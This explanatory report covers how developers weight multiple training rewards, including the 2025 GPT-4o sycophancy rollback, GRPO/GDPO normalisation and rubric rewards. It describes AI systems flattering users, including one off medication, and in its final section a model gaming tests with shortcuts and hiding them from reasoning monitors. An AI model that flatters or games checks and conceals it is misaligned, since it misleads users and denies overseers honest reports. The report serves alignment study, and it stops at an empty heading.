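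Multipliers can also guard against over-optimisation. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes constrained RLHF, a method that Moskovitz and colleagues published in 2023. They first look for each reward model's "proxy point", the score beyond which further increases no longer improve real quality. Training then raises each score only as far as its proxy point, using a separate multiplier for each reward model. However, developers need a trusted measure of real quality to find the proxy points, and if such a measure were easy to obtain, they would probably train on it directly.

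Multipliers react to past results, so they can overshoot. The 2025 paper found that the original method of keeping them within bounds made them respond too slowly, so they stayed high long after the model had met its limits. It replaced that method with a simple cap. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty instead of adjusting multipliers. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) uses both chosen weights, for goals that a developer is willing to trade, and adjustable multipliers, for goals with firm limits. This division seems the most sensible, since people have to set exchange rates only between goals they are willing to trade.

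### Choosing the trade-off after training

All these methods fix the balance before anyone uses the model. DeepMind's researchers had already written in 2022 that the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness should eventually be adjustable at the time of use. *Rewarded soups* (2023) offers a way to postpone the decision. Developers start with one language model and train a separate copy on each reward. They then average the copies' parameters, the internal numbers that determine what a model writes:

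parameters = (1 − a) × helpful copy + a × safe copy

If a parameter is 0.4 in the helpful copy and 0.8 in the safe one, it becomes 0.5 when a, the weight on the safe copy, is 0.25. Two training runs are enough to try any value of a, while testing eleven reward weights in the usual way would take eleven runs. Averaging works only if the copies stay similar enough, so they share a starting point.

The paper reports that averaging gave efficient trade-offs on several large tasks, meaning that neither goal could improve without a loss on the other. It also presents the method as a way to serve people with different values and make the choice more transparent. But setting the averaging weight a to 0.5 does not guarantee half the gain in safety, so developers have to test the averaged model at each setting they plan to use. Like an ensemble, averaging also can't remove an error that both reward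 models share.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* postpones the choice further, applying the trade-off between reward and cost while the language model writes each answer. This leaves the model itself unchanged, so a company could make a chatbot more cautious without retraining it, and an auditor who checked only the training reward would miss the change.

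## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI changed the mix of rewards it used to train GPT-4o, the default language model in its chatbot, ChatGPT. The new version flattered people and agreed with them whether or not they were right, a behaviour researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two explanations, which describe how the company adds a reward, tests the result and decides whether to release it.

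### From release to rollback

Most of the dates come from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the second of the two posts.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI began the release |
| Friday 25 April | It completed the release |
| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 April | Users complained, and staff studied early usage and feedback. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation |
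| Monday 28 April | OpenAI began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours |
| Tuesday 29 April | It published a short explanation |
| Friday 2 May | It published the fuller one |

Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune that users spent the weekend sharing examples on social media. One person mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it "has potential". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a more worrying exchange with a user who had stopped taking medication and heard radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." Users chose which examples to post, so the posts can't show how common such replies were, but OpenAI agreed that the update had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

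The rollback returned users to a version that was also too sycophantic. The New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that OpenAI staff called the April version HH and the March version they restored GG. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, which included GG. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have meant losing gains in mathematics, science and coding.

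### How a new reward weakened an old one

OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several rewards at once, which cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, the company's written description of how its models should behave. The April update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. It also changed the training data and memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it alone, but OpenAI concluded that together they had weakened the influence of its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

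A reward can lose influence even if its weight stays the same. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan, and training compares an honest answer with a flattering one. In this invented example, every reward has a weight of 1, and a reward for warmth represents the update's other changes.

| Rewards in use | Honest answer | Flattering answer | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main reward | 0.80 | 0.50 | Honest, by 0.30 |
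| Main + thumbs | 0.80 + 0.40 = 1.20 | 0.50 + 0.60 = 1.10 | Honest, by 0.10 |
| Main + warmth | 0.80 + 0.30 = 1.10 | 0.50 + 0.45 = 0.95 | Honest, by 0.15 |
| Main + thumbs + warmth | 1.50 | 1.55 | Flattering, by 0.05 |

A team testing either new reward alone would find that the honest answer still scores higher overall. Using both rewards together trains the model towards flattery, even though the main reward still scores the honest answer 0.30 higher.

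If the three rewards vary equally and independently, the main reward accounts for only a third of the variation in the total, down from 100% when it was the only reward. Engineers would have to raise its weight from 1 to 3 to bring that share back up to 82%. If the training code rescales the total to a fixed spread, as Meta's did for Llama 2, a one-point difference in the main reward at a weight of 1 moves the final score by only 0.58 points.

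OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but the company called it an early assessment. In its posts, OpenAI gives no weights and describes no experiment that removed only the thumbs reward. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the teams that examined HH also concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. But if the new reward arrived with HH, it can't explain why GG was already too sycophantic. Something outside training may also have contributed. Georgetown Law quotes Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, as saying that the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects.

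It is also unclear how new the use of thumbs data was. OpenAI's first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described such feedback as a normal part of shaping the company's models, but the second described an additional reward based on it. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) was surprised that OpenAI had apparently collected the clicks for a couple of years before using them this way.

Later research suggests that people's preference for agreement is modest on average but can be strong on personal questions. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Meta graded how agreeable answers were in three collections of human comparisons. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between two answers, the more agreeable answer won in 28.4% of cases and the less agreeable one in 19.8%. The rest were ties. When the user had made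 an invalid claim about morality or a relationship, the gap grew from about 9 percentage points to 23. In another collection, with annotators from five countries, the less agreeable answer won slightly more often on such claims.

Voting between two answers differs from rating one's own conversation with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but a reward learned from those ratings could have the same uneven bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found some support for OpenAI's suspicion about memory. Placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points across 14 models.

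### Why the checks did not stop the release

OpenAI tested each candidate offline on fixed sets of questions about subjects such as mathematics, coding, chat and personality. HH generally did well. None of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec included an instruction to avoid it. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work was not part of the release process. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

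OpenAI's safety tests could block a release, but they mainly covered direct harm by malicious users, along with high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide and health. Neither category included users who wanted praise for a bad plan. OpenAI also measured problems such as hallucination and deception, but it used the results more to track progress than to block a launch.

The expert testers came closest to catching the fault. These staff know the Model Spec well and spend time talking to each candidate, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". OpenAI wrote that some of them felt HH was slightly off, but that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in this testing and some were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a clearer warning. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to validate users and to keep conversations going,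 and three employees said the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI may mean only that sycophancy wasn't on the testers' list of things to check. If the employees are right, though, staff had identified sycophancy as a problem before the company released the update.

In the A/B tests, OpenAI compared candidate versions by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between two answers, and their usage patterns. Four employees told the Times that the version called HH stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily.

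These tests were badly suited to finding the fault because they partly measured what training had just rewarded. Facebook's tests had the same problem when it judged its feed by the points it used to rank posts. Averages also hide rare harms. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That would be about 70 people in a test of 100,000, too few to change the average thumbs-up or thumbs-down score much.

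### Who decided, and on what evidence

OpenAI wrote that it launched the model despite its testers' doubts because of positive signals from users who had tried it, and that this was the wrong decision. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update, but neither OpenAI's posts nor the Times report names the person who gave final approval. Georgetown Law's brief, whose writers include former chief technologists of two US consumer protection agencies, lists that person's identity among its open questions.

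The evidence that return rates influenced the choice is fairly strong. It includes the four employees' accounts and Turley's statement in an interview that OpenAI hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used ChatGPT, which was controversial internally. The Times reports that daily and weekly returns had become an important measure by April 2025. In August 2025, OpenAI confirmed that it pays attention to both.

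OpenAI used return rates to choose among a handful of finished candidates, which doesn't show that it trained GPT-4o to bring people back. Choosing this way shapes a model much less than thousands of training steps do, but it still favours flattery if flattery makes people return. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes two experiments in which people who talked to a sycophantic AI were more likely to say they would use it again and less likely to say they should apologise or change their behaviour.

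### What OpenAI promised and what it did

In its two posts, OpenAI promised to:

- test for sycophancy before release
- let problems of behaviour and personality block a launch, even when A/B tests look good
- give expert testers' judgment more weight
- let some users try certain updates early and comment on them
- announce even subtle updates and their known limitations
- revise its use of feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction
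- offer a choice of personalities

As of July 2025, Georgetown Law could not confirm that OpenAI had carried out its corrections, because the company had published only summaries and had not arranged independent checks.

The clearest evidence of change came with GPT-5 that August. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a training reward. On a fixed set of test conversations, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 chat model 0.052 (lower is better). In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% among paying users. OpenAI had therefore countered a harmful reward partly by adding an opposing one. The card does not state whether the same grader produced the training reward and the test scores. If it did, the tests could miss any flattery the grader had missed in training.

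OpenAI then widened its tests to related harms. It worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an update launched on 3 October 2025. Its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports tests in which a simulated user holds a long conversation about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. The company also looked for undesirable responses on these subjects during A/B tests, a check it had not described in 2025. Both methods are closer to the way people come to harm than single questions with fixed wording are.

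It is less clear that a bad result now blocks a launch. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that in the simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of acceptable replies fell from 96.7% for the previous model to 90.1% for a new one. The drop was statistically significant, but OpenAI released the model in August 2026, saying it had seen no increase in undesirable responses during online experiments. As in April 2025, reassuring results from live users outweighed a warning. This time OpenAI had looked for the harm itself instead of counting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the new model still did better than a version from that May, which scored 85.2%. However, a live trial has to be very large to detect a change in such a rare harm.

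The same document covers emotional reliance but has no section on sycophancy. OpenAI may still test for sycophancy internally, but readers can't use this document to compare the new model with GPT-5 on it. OpenAI has improved its disclosure in another way. In 2025 it said that its release notes had contained too little information about the changes, and by 2026 it was publishing test results, including bad ones, for updates to its everyday chat model.

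### A reward for nerdiness

OpenAI kept its promise to offer a choice of personalities, partly under pressure from users. According to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), many had become attached to GPT-4o and complained that GPT-5 had lost their previous rapport, and Altman brought the old model back for paying users. One of the personalities, "Nerdy", had its own training reward, which had the side effect of making OpenAI's models fill their metaphors with goblins and gremlins, as the company explains in *Where the goblins came from* (2026).

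Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. A later investigation found that the Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Researchers compared how each reward scored answers to the same training task with and without creature words such as "goblin". The Nerdy reward favoured answers with these words in 76.2% of the datasets. The pattern also spread to answers without the Nerdy personality, in part because engineers may reuse a model's own answers as training examples.

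OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had already begun training, so engineers had to instruct it not to mention goblins.

Engineers could also use this method to see which reward favours flattery before they combine the rewards, by comparing how each one scores flattering and honest answers to the same question. OpenAI says the investigation produced new tools for auditing its models. But users and employees were again the first to notice the problem, and the company took months to trace it to a reward.

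### Should user approval train a model?

Some critics want OpenAI to use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings only to assess a model and never to train it. Users rate a response before they know how its advice turned out, so someone who enjoys praise for a bad business plan may approve of it before losing any money. Training is also very good at finding the easiest ways to get approval. And once a company trains on these ratings, a rise in thumbs-up is no longer independent evidence that the model has improved.

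OpenAI defended the signal as often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Users can spot failures that no tester thought of, such as an answer that ignored half the question. The research at Meta also gives some support to keeping the data, since much of people's preference for agreeable answers appeared where the user was right. Discarding all the data would therefore lose good information. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest checking which kinds of claims the preferences come from and reweighting the data before training.

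Replacing users with an automated judge would not necessarily help. When the same researchers trained a small model with grading instructions that emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness, it agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than when the instructions played those values down. They deliberately chose values likely to cause this, so the result shows that it can happen, but not how often.

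The critics are right that training on approval makes its biases worse, but their rule would not have been enough in April 2025, because HH also won the A/B tests, which used approval only as a measure. A company would also need a separate test for sycophancy, and managers willing to reject a popular model that failed it. OpenAI's argument is stronger for thumbs-down than for thumbs-up, though people may click thumbs-down on a correct answer they didn't want to hear.

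OpenAI makes a similar defence of return rates. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), the company wrote that it does not measure success by time spent or clicks, and that people come back because ChatGPT is useful. Some surely do, but when OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied 981 people over a month, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The study doesn't prove that ChatGPT harmed them, since loneliness may cause heavy use as well as result from it, but it does make frequent use a poor sign that a person is benefiting.

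OpenAI wrote in the same post that it had changed how it uses feedback but didn't explain how, so outsiders can't tell whether thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings still train the model. Users' preferences do train ChatGPT's router, which decides which GPT-5 model answers a question. That October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Turley told employees that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily active users 5% by the end of the year. Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets* later cited a Wall Street Journal report that Altman wanted "better use of user signals". Futurism took this to mean accepting more sycophancy in exchange for engagement, but the phrase could equally describe better measurement.

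## Mixed rewards in reinforcement learning, 2025 and 2026

Developers now combine user approval with other rewards. A program can check the result of a mathematics problem with a known answer, or run tests on a programming task. These checks replace the reward model where they work, but they cover only part of what a company wants from a chatbot. A correct answer can still be far too long, switch languages halfway or ignore the requested format. Developers therefore add other rewards, including scores from reward models and from written checklists called rubrics.

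*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model with rule-based rewards for the outcome, a length penalty and a reward for keeping to one language. The paper's own experiments, run at Nvidia, used the first four signals in this table. The fifth is typical of rubric rewards.

| Signal | What the training code does | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Correct mathematics | Compares the final answer with the known one | 0 or 1 |
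| Length | Checks that the response stays within 4,000 tokens | 0 or 1 |
| Format | Checks that the required parts appear in the right order | 0 or 1 |
| Correct use of tools | Compares the tools and settings the model chose with a reference | −3 to 3 |
| Rubric | Calculates the weighted share of a checklist that the answer meets | 0 to 1 |

If a developer adds the format and tool scores without adjusting them, a perfect tool call scores six points higher than the worst one, while a perfect format scores one point higher than the worst.

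A list of signals doesn't show how much each one counts relative to the others. Liu and colleagues name the parts of DeepSeek's reward but give no weights. OpenAI's account of its "Nerdy" reward gives neither the reward's weight nor the other rewards used in the same training. Outsiders can therefore apply the indifference check much more easily to research papers that print their formulas than to the chatbots most people use.

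### Scoring answers against each other

Much of this research uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a training method from 2024. Older methods trained a second model to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO instead compares several answers to the same prompt:

1. The language model writes a group of answers, for example 4 or 16.
2. The training code adds up the rewards for each answer.
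3. It subtracts the group's average total from each answer's total and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives the answer's "advantage".
4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. Larger advantages have a stronger effect.

The division in the third step can erase useful information when there are several rewards. Suppose the model writes two answers to each prompt, and each answer can earn one point for correctness and one for format. The answers to one prompt score 0 and 1, and the answers to another score 0 and 2.

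| Totals for the two answers | Average | Standard deviation | Advantages under GRPO | Advantages with separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.71 | −0.71 and +0.71 | −0.71 and +0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | 1.0 | 1.41 | −0.71 and +0.71 | −1.41 and +1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 0.71 | −0.71 and +0.71 | −0.71 and +0.71 |

GRPO reinforces an answer that meets both goals only as strongly as one that meets a single goal, because it divides the gap between an answer's reward and the group average by the group's standard deviation, and a larger gap also makes the standard deviation larger.

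GRPO loses less information than this example suggests. In a group with total rewards of 0, 1 and 2, it still gives the best answer a higher advantage than the middle one. The lost information is mainly about differences between prompts, and two answers per prompt is the extreme case.

### Normalising each reward separately

The last column of the table shows GDPO, Liu and colleagues' remedy. The training code normalises correctness and format separately within the group, then adds the results. An answer that beats its rival on both gets 0.71 twice. A final step rescales the advantages across the whole training batch so they don't grow as developers add rewards. Without this step, some training runs failed.

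*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) had already proposed nearly the same method for a different reason. It showed that under GRPO, rewards with a larger spread dominate training. In its simulation, two rewards both have a weight of 1, but one has a standard deviation of 1 and the other 5. If they are independent, the second accounts for 25/26, or 96%, of the variance in the total. Normalising the rewards separately makes each account for half. DeepMind had done something similar for Sparrow in 2022, but normalised with running averages instead of statistics from the answers to one prompt.

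Their translation experiment shows what can happen when one reward dominates. They trained small models to translate English into readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. GPT-4o-mini then judged the translations against those of the untrained model. These are the results for a Llama model with about three billion parameters.

| Training | Accuracy score | Readability score | Wins against the untrained model |
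|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0% |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.63 | 0.77 | 42.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

The readability reward penalised difficult Japanese words, and the GRPO model eventually stopped using Japanese characters. In one example, it shortened an English sentence without translating it and received a readability score of 0.99. The MO-GRPO model translated the sentence, but clumsily, describing people working "from home work". A reward for writing in the requested language would probably have exposed the GRPO model's failure immediately.

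MO-GRPO had a higher win rate than GRPO in all five combinations of model and language that Ichihara and colleagues tested. Neither training reward came from the judge that decided the wins, so the win rates are better evidence of improvement than a rise in the rewards themselves.

Separate normalisation also means that weights have to be applied after each reward is normalised. If an engineer multiplies the readability score by 0.1 beforehand, its standard deviation shrinks tenfold too, so normalisation cancels the weight. GDPO therefore applies weights to the normalised advantages.

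Equal weights can still leave a conflict between rewards unresolved, and someone then has to decide which reward matters more. Liu and colleagues give the example of three answers that score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on another. They write that GDPO would produce non-zero advantages here. It does for each reward separately, but the two sets of advantages are exact opposites and cancel when added with equal weights.

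### How much the separate normalisation helped

Liu and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters five times with GDPO and five times with GRPO, then tested its tool use. Average accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and the share of answers in the correct format was 80.7% with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. For a model twice the size, GDPO's advantage was 1.7 percentage points in accuracy and 0.6 in correct format.

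They also tried subtracting the group average without dividing by the standard deviation, a simpler remedy that DeepSeek V3.2 uses. Trained this way, the 1.5-billion-parameter model never produced the correct format. The method doesn't always fail, since DeepSeek trained a large model with it, and in Ichihara and colleagues' translation tests it beat ordinary GRPO in four of five cases.

In the mathematics experiments, the researchers rewarded models for correct answers and for keeping responses to at most 4,000 tokens. They compared GDPO with GRPO on three models and five benchmarks. GDPO produced fewer responses over the limit in all 15 comparisons, and it was more accurate in ten, equally accurate in one and less accurate in four.

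Both methods also made the models less accurate on AIME, a difficult American math competition. One small Qwen model solved 63.7% of the problems before training, 54.6% after GRPO and 56.9% after GDPO, so the drop was about a quarter smaller with GDPO.

When Liu and colleagues added a third reward, a point for programs that ran without errors, the share with errors fell on all four coding benchmarks. But under GDPO, the average share of tests passed also fell on all four, by between 0.2 and 3.3 percentage points. The drop in tests passed is a measured example of the problem OpenAI suspected in GPT-4o, that new rewards had diluted an old one.

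Other developers soon adopted GDPO. *APE* (2026) uses it to train a system that improves prompts for image generators, and *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses it for a model that searches for information before answering.

### When a lower weight changes almost nothing

In the mathematics runs, the models learned to be brief within about 100 of the 500 training steps, and their accuracy fell at first. To correct this, Liu and colleagues tried reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 while keeping the weight on correctness at 1. Weights of 0.75 and 0.5 barely changed the share of overlong responses, and only 0.25 had a clear effect.

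The indifference check suggests why. In a plain sum with a length weight of w, a long response scores higher on average only if its extra reasoning raises the chance of a correct answer by more than w. At a weight of 0.5, the chance must rise by more than 50 percentage points. Suppose a short response to a hard problem has a 10% chance of being right and a long one 30%. Even at a weight of 0.25, the short response averages 0.35 and the long one 0.30. The long one scores higher only if the weight is below 0.2.

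The plain sum also gives a short wrong answer the same reward as a long correct one when both weights are 1. Liu and colleagues therefore tried giving the length point only to correct answers.

| Answer | Plain sum | Length point only if correct |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 2 | 2 |
| Correct and long | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong and short | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 |

The model no longer earns any reward by giving up quickly. On the hard problem, the short response now averages 0.20 even at a length weight of 1, less than the long response's 0.30.

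The change had a large effect on a DeepSeek model with seven billion parameters.

| Training | AIME accuracy | Responses over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, plain sum | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, plain sum | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length point only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length point only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Only the last version was more accurate than the untrained model, and it still wrote far fewer long responses. Its gain of 2.3 points is less than one problem on a 30-problem exam, so it is weak evidence of better mathematics. The recovery from the plain sum is larger, and came from changing the condition for a reward without changing its weight. Once the condition was in place, lowering the length weight also had a steadier effect, as each lower setting produced more long responses.

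### Turning "essential" into a number

Programs can't check most answers about medicine or writing in this way. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues at Scale AI, 2025) gave each prompt its own checklist of 7 to 20 items. A language model wrote the items after reading a reference answer and labelled each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall. A second model then judged whether a new answer met each item.

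The researchers set the weights by hand at 1.0 for an essential item, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for a pitfall. The reward is the total weight of the items an answer meets, divided by the total weight of all items. They wrote pitfalls in positive form, such as "The response avoids misinformation", so an answer earns the 0.9 by avoiding the error.

Suppose someone describes chest pain, and the rubric has one essential item (call an ambulance), two important items, three optional items and one pitfall. The weights add up to 1.0 + 1.4 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 4.2.

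| Answer | Items met | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | Everything except calling an ambulance | 3.2 / 4.2 = 0.76 |
| B | Calling an ambulance, one important item and the pitfall | 2.6 / 4.2 = 0.62 |
| C | Only the pitfall, because the answer is blank | 0.9 / 4.2 = 0.21 |

A has the highest total because four optional items are worth more than one essential item, which few doctors would accept in this case. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls this compensation and describes grouping items so that an answer earns credit only if it meets every item in the group. The paper's standard formula also gives forbidden behaviour a negative weight, so a blank answer would earn nothing for avoiding it.

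*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) goes further and sets the whole reward to zero if an answer fails one essential item, only partly meets two, repeats itself or mixes languages. Under this rule, answer A would score 0 and B would keep its 0.62. But if every answer in a group fails an essential item, they all receive zero, their advantages are also zero, and the model learns nothing from the differences between them. A judge's mistake about one essential item also changes the reward much more.

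*RUBAS* (2026), a method for training AI agents to act safely, has a less severe rule. It groups items into dimensions and gives each dimension a fixed weight between 0 and 3. Breaking a strict rule brings a penalty only in its own dimension, so good scores in other dimensions can offset it. The researchers chose the weights by comparing training runs, and used different weights for harmless and harmful requests. This suits an agent better than a single set of weights would, because refusing a harmless request is worse than refusing a harmful one.

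### Fixed weights against a judge's overall score

Gunjal and colleagues also tried a version without numerical weights, in which the judge saw the rubric and its labels and gave the answer a single score from 1 to 10. This version worked best overall. The researchers describe fixed weighted sums as easier to interpret but potentially brittle.

The language model acting as judge still has to weigh the rubric items against each other, so this method moves the weights from the formula into the model. An auditor could no longer read the weights but could estimate them by changing one item at a time and recording how the score changes. If the company replaced the judge, the weights might change without anyone editing the rubric.

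On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations with checklists written by doctors, the best method improved the score by up to 31% in relative terms over training that scored answers without a rubric. GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and this test, so some of the gain may reflect how that model tends to grade. On a multiple-choice science test, where the judge's tendencies mattered much less, the gain was up to 7%.

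Another experiment compared doctors' rubrics with synthetic ones. On 1,000 HealthBench prompts, models trained on the doctors' rubrics scored 34.8%, compared with 35.9% for synthetic rubrics based on reference answers and 32.0% for synthetic rubrics written without them. Most of the expertise appears to have come from the reference answers, so doctors would still be needed to write good answers even if they no longer wrote the rubrics.

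### Equal influence between rubric items

Equal weights don't give rubric items equal influence if the judge is more confident about some than others. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied scores that measure a judge's confidence as the log-probability of "Yes" minus that of "No". They define an item's gain as its average score for answers that meet it minus its average score for answers that don't.

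Suppose the item "states the correct dose" averages +18 when met and −12 when not, and "shows empathy" averages +4 and −2. The gains are 30 and 6, so the dose item has five times the influence at equal weights. Applying GDPO's logic would mean rescaling both gains to 1. Fan and colleagues rescaled gains this way using the true labels, which a developer wouldn't normally have. On one dataset, the share of answer groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.30% to 70.26%. Performance fell in five of the six combinations of dataset and scoring method they report for this judge.

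Rescaling magnifies errors along with the useful signal. If the judge's scores typically err by 6 on the dose and 4 on empathy, dividing by the gains turns these errors into 0.20 and 0.67. Empathy, the vaguer item, then adds more than three times as much error as the dose. This is a reason to give it less weight, as Milli and colleagues' rule for feeds does with signals that have noisier predictions. A judge's low confidence can justify giving an item less influence, but it can also mean that the judge is bad at recognising something important.

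The imbalance caused mistakes. The original scores ranked a pair of answers correctly 99.00% of the time when the imbalance favoured the better answer, but only 86.44% of the time when it favoured the worse one. Fan and colleagues therefore limit how much any one item can change the difference between two answers' scores, and leave smaller differences unchanged. They report that, of the methods they compared, this one gave the best rankings and, when used for training, the best score on a writing test.

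Turning the judge's confidence into yes-or-no verdicts, which the first rubric rewards used, did much worse. Only 31.41% of groups were entirely correct, partly because counting verdicts produces many ties. However, Fan and colleagues define the better answer as the one that meets more items, so their test can't show whether an essential item should count for more than an optional one.

### Weights that change as the model learns

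The effect of a fixed weight can also change during one training run, because the model learns some goals sooner than others. *SAW* (2026) points out that separate normalisation doesn't solve this, because once a model has mastered a goal, its answers all score about the same on it, and the small remaining differences are mostly noise.

Normalisation then amplifies the noise. If 8 of 16 answers meet the length limit, those 8 receive a length advantage of +0.97 and the others receive −0.97. If 15 of 16 meet it, they receive +0.25 and the one that doesn't receives −3.75. That answer may be only a few tokens over the limit and the only correct one in the group. Its correctness advantage would then be +3.75, and at equal weights the two would cancel.

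*SAW* adjusts the weights according to the stage of learning, with little extra computation. Older methods needed several more passes through the model at every step to compare how each goal would change the model's parameters. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) gives more weight to the goals with the most room to improve, and reports better trade-offs than its baselines on all goals.

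These methods adjust weights according to learning progress, whereas the multipliers in Safe RLHF rise when the model breaks a stated limit. Learning progress is a poor measure of a goal's importance. A developer may care more about keeping a safety score at 99% than about raising a style score from 60% to 80%, but the style score has more room to improve. Fast progress can also be a warning sign, as when the translation model raised its readability score by abandoning Japanese.

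Weights that change during training also complicate an audit. If correctness and length start at 0.5 each and end at 0.9 and 0.1, the ratio of the correctness weight to the length weight rises from 1 to 9. An auditor would need a record of the weights at each stage, because the final pair alone would be misleading about how the model learned to be brief.

### Google's penalty on written reasoning

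A suitable weight does not help if it is applied to the wrong signal. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. A model takes a shortcut when it earns the reward without doing the task properly, for example by writing a program that recognises the tests and prints the expected results.

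*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words related to shortcuts appeared 61% less often in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If those features are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent shortcuts rose from about 11 to 46, while those the model mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. The 61% drop in related words therefore greatly exaggerates any improvement.

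A hypothetical programming task shows why a larger penalty wouldn't have helped. Passing the tests earns one point. An honest attempt passes 40% of the time, and a shortcut always passes.

| Penalty | Honest attempt | Shortcut, discussed in the reasoning | Shortcut, not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 for discussing a shortcut | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 2 for discussing a shortcut | 0.4 | −1.0 | 1.0 |
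| 2 for a shortcut in the code | 0.4 | −1.0 | −1.0 |

Raising the penalty from 0.5 to 2 makes open discussion score much lower, but the silent shortcut still scores highest. The honest attempt scores highest only when the penalty depends on the code. That penalty must also be large enough, since a penalty of 0.5 on the code would leave both shortcuts at 0.5, still above the honest attempt.

Google compared the run with a similar one in which the penalty no longer covered the reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. This suggests that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them, though the evidence comes from one small run that wasn't part of any production model's training. Google gave the case as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

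The rule has a drawback, because the reasoning is often the easiest place to recognise a shortcut. A detector that reads only the code will miss some shortcuts, and training on its verdicts may favour those. But developers who leave the reasoning out of the reward can still read it to find out what the detector missed. If they penalise the reasoning, they lose that independent check, much as OpenAI lost one when it trained on the same kind of approval it used in its tests.

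### A reward that spread beyond its purpose

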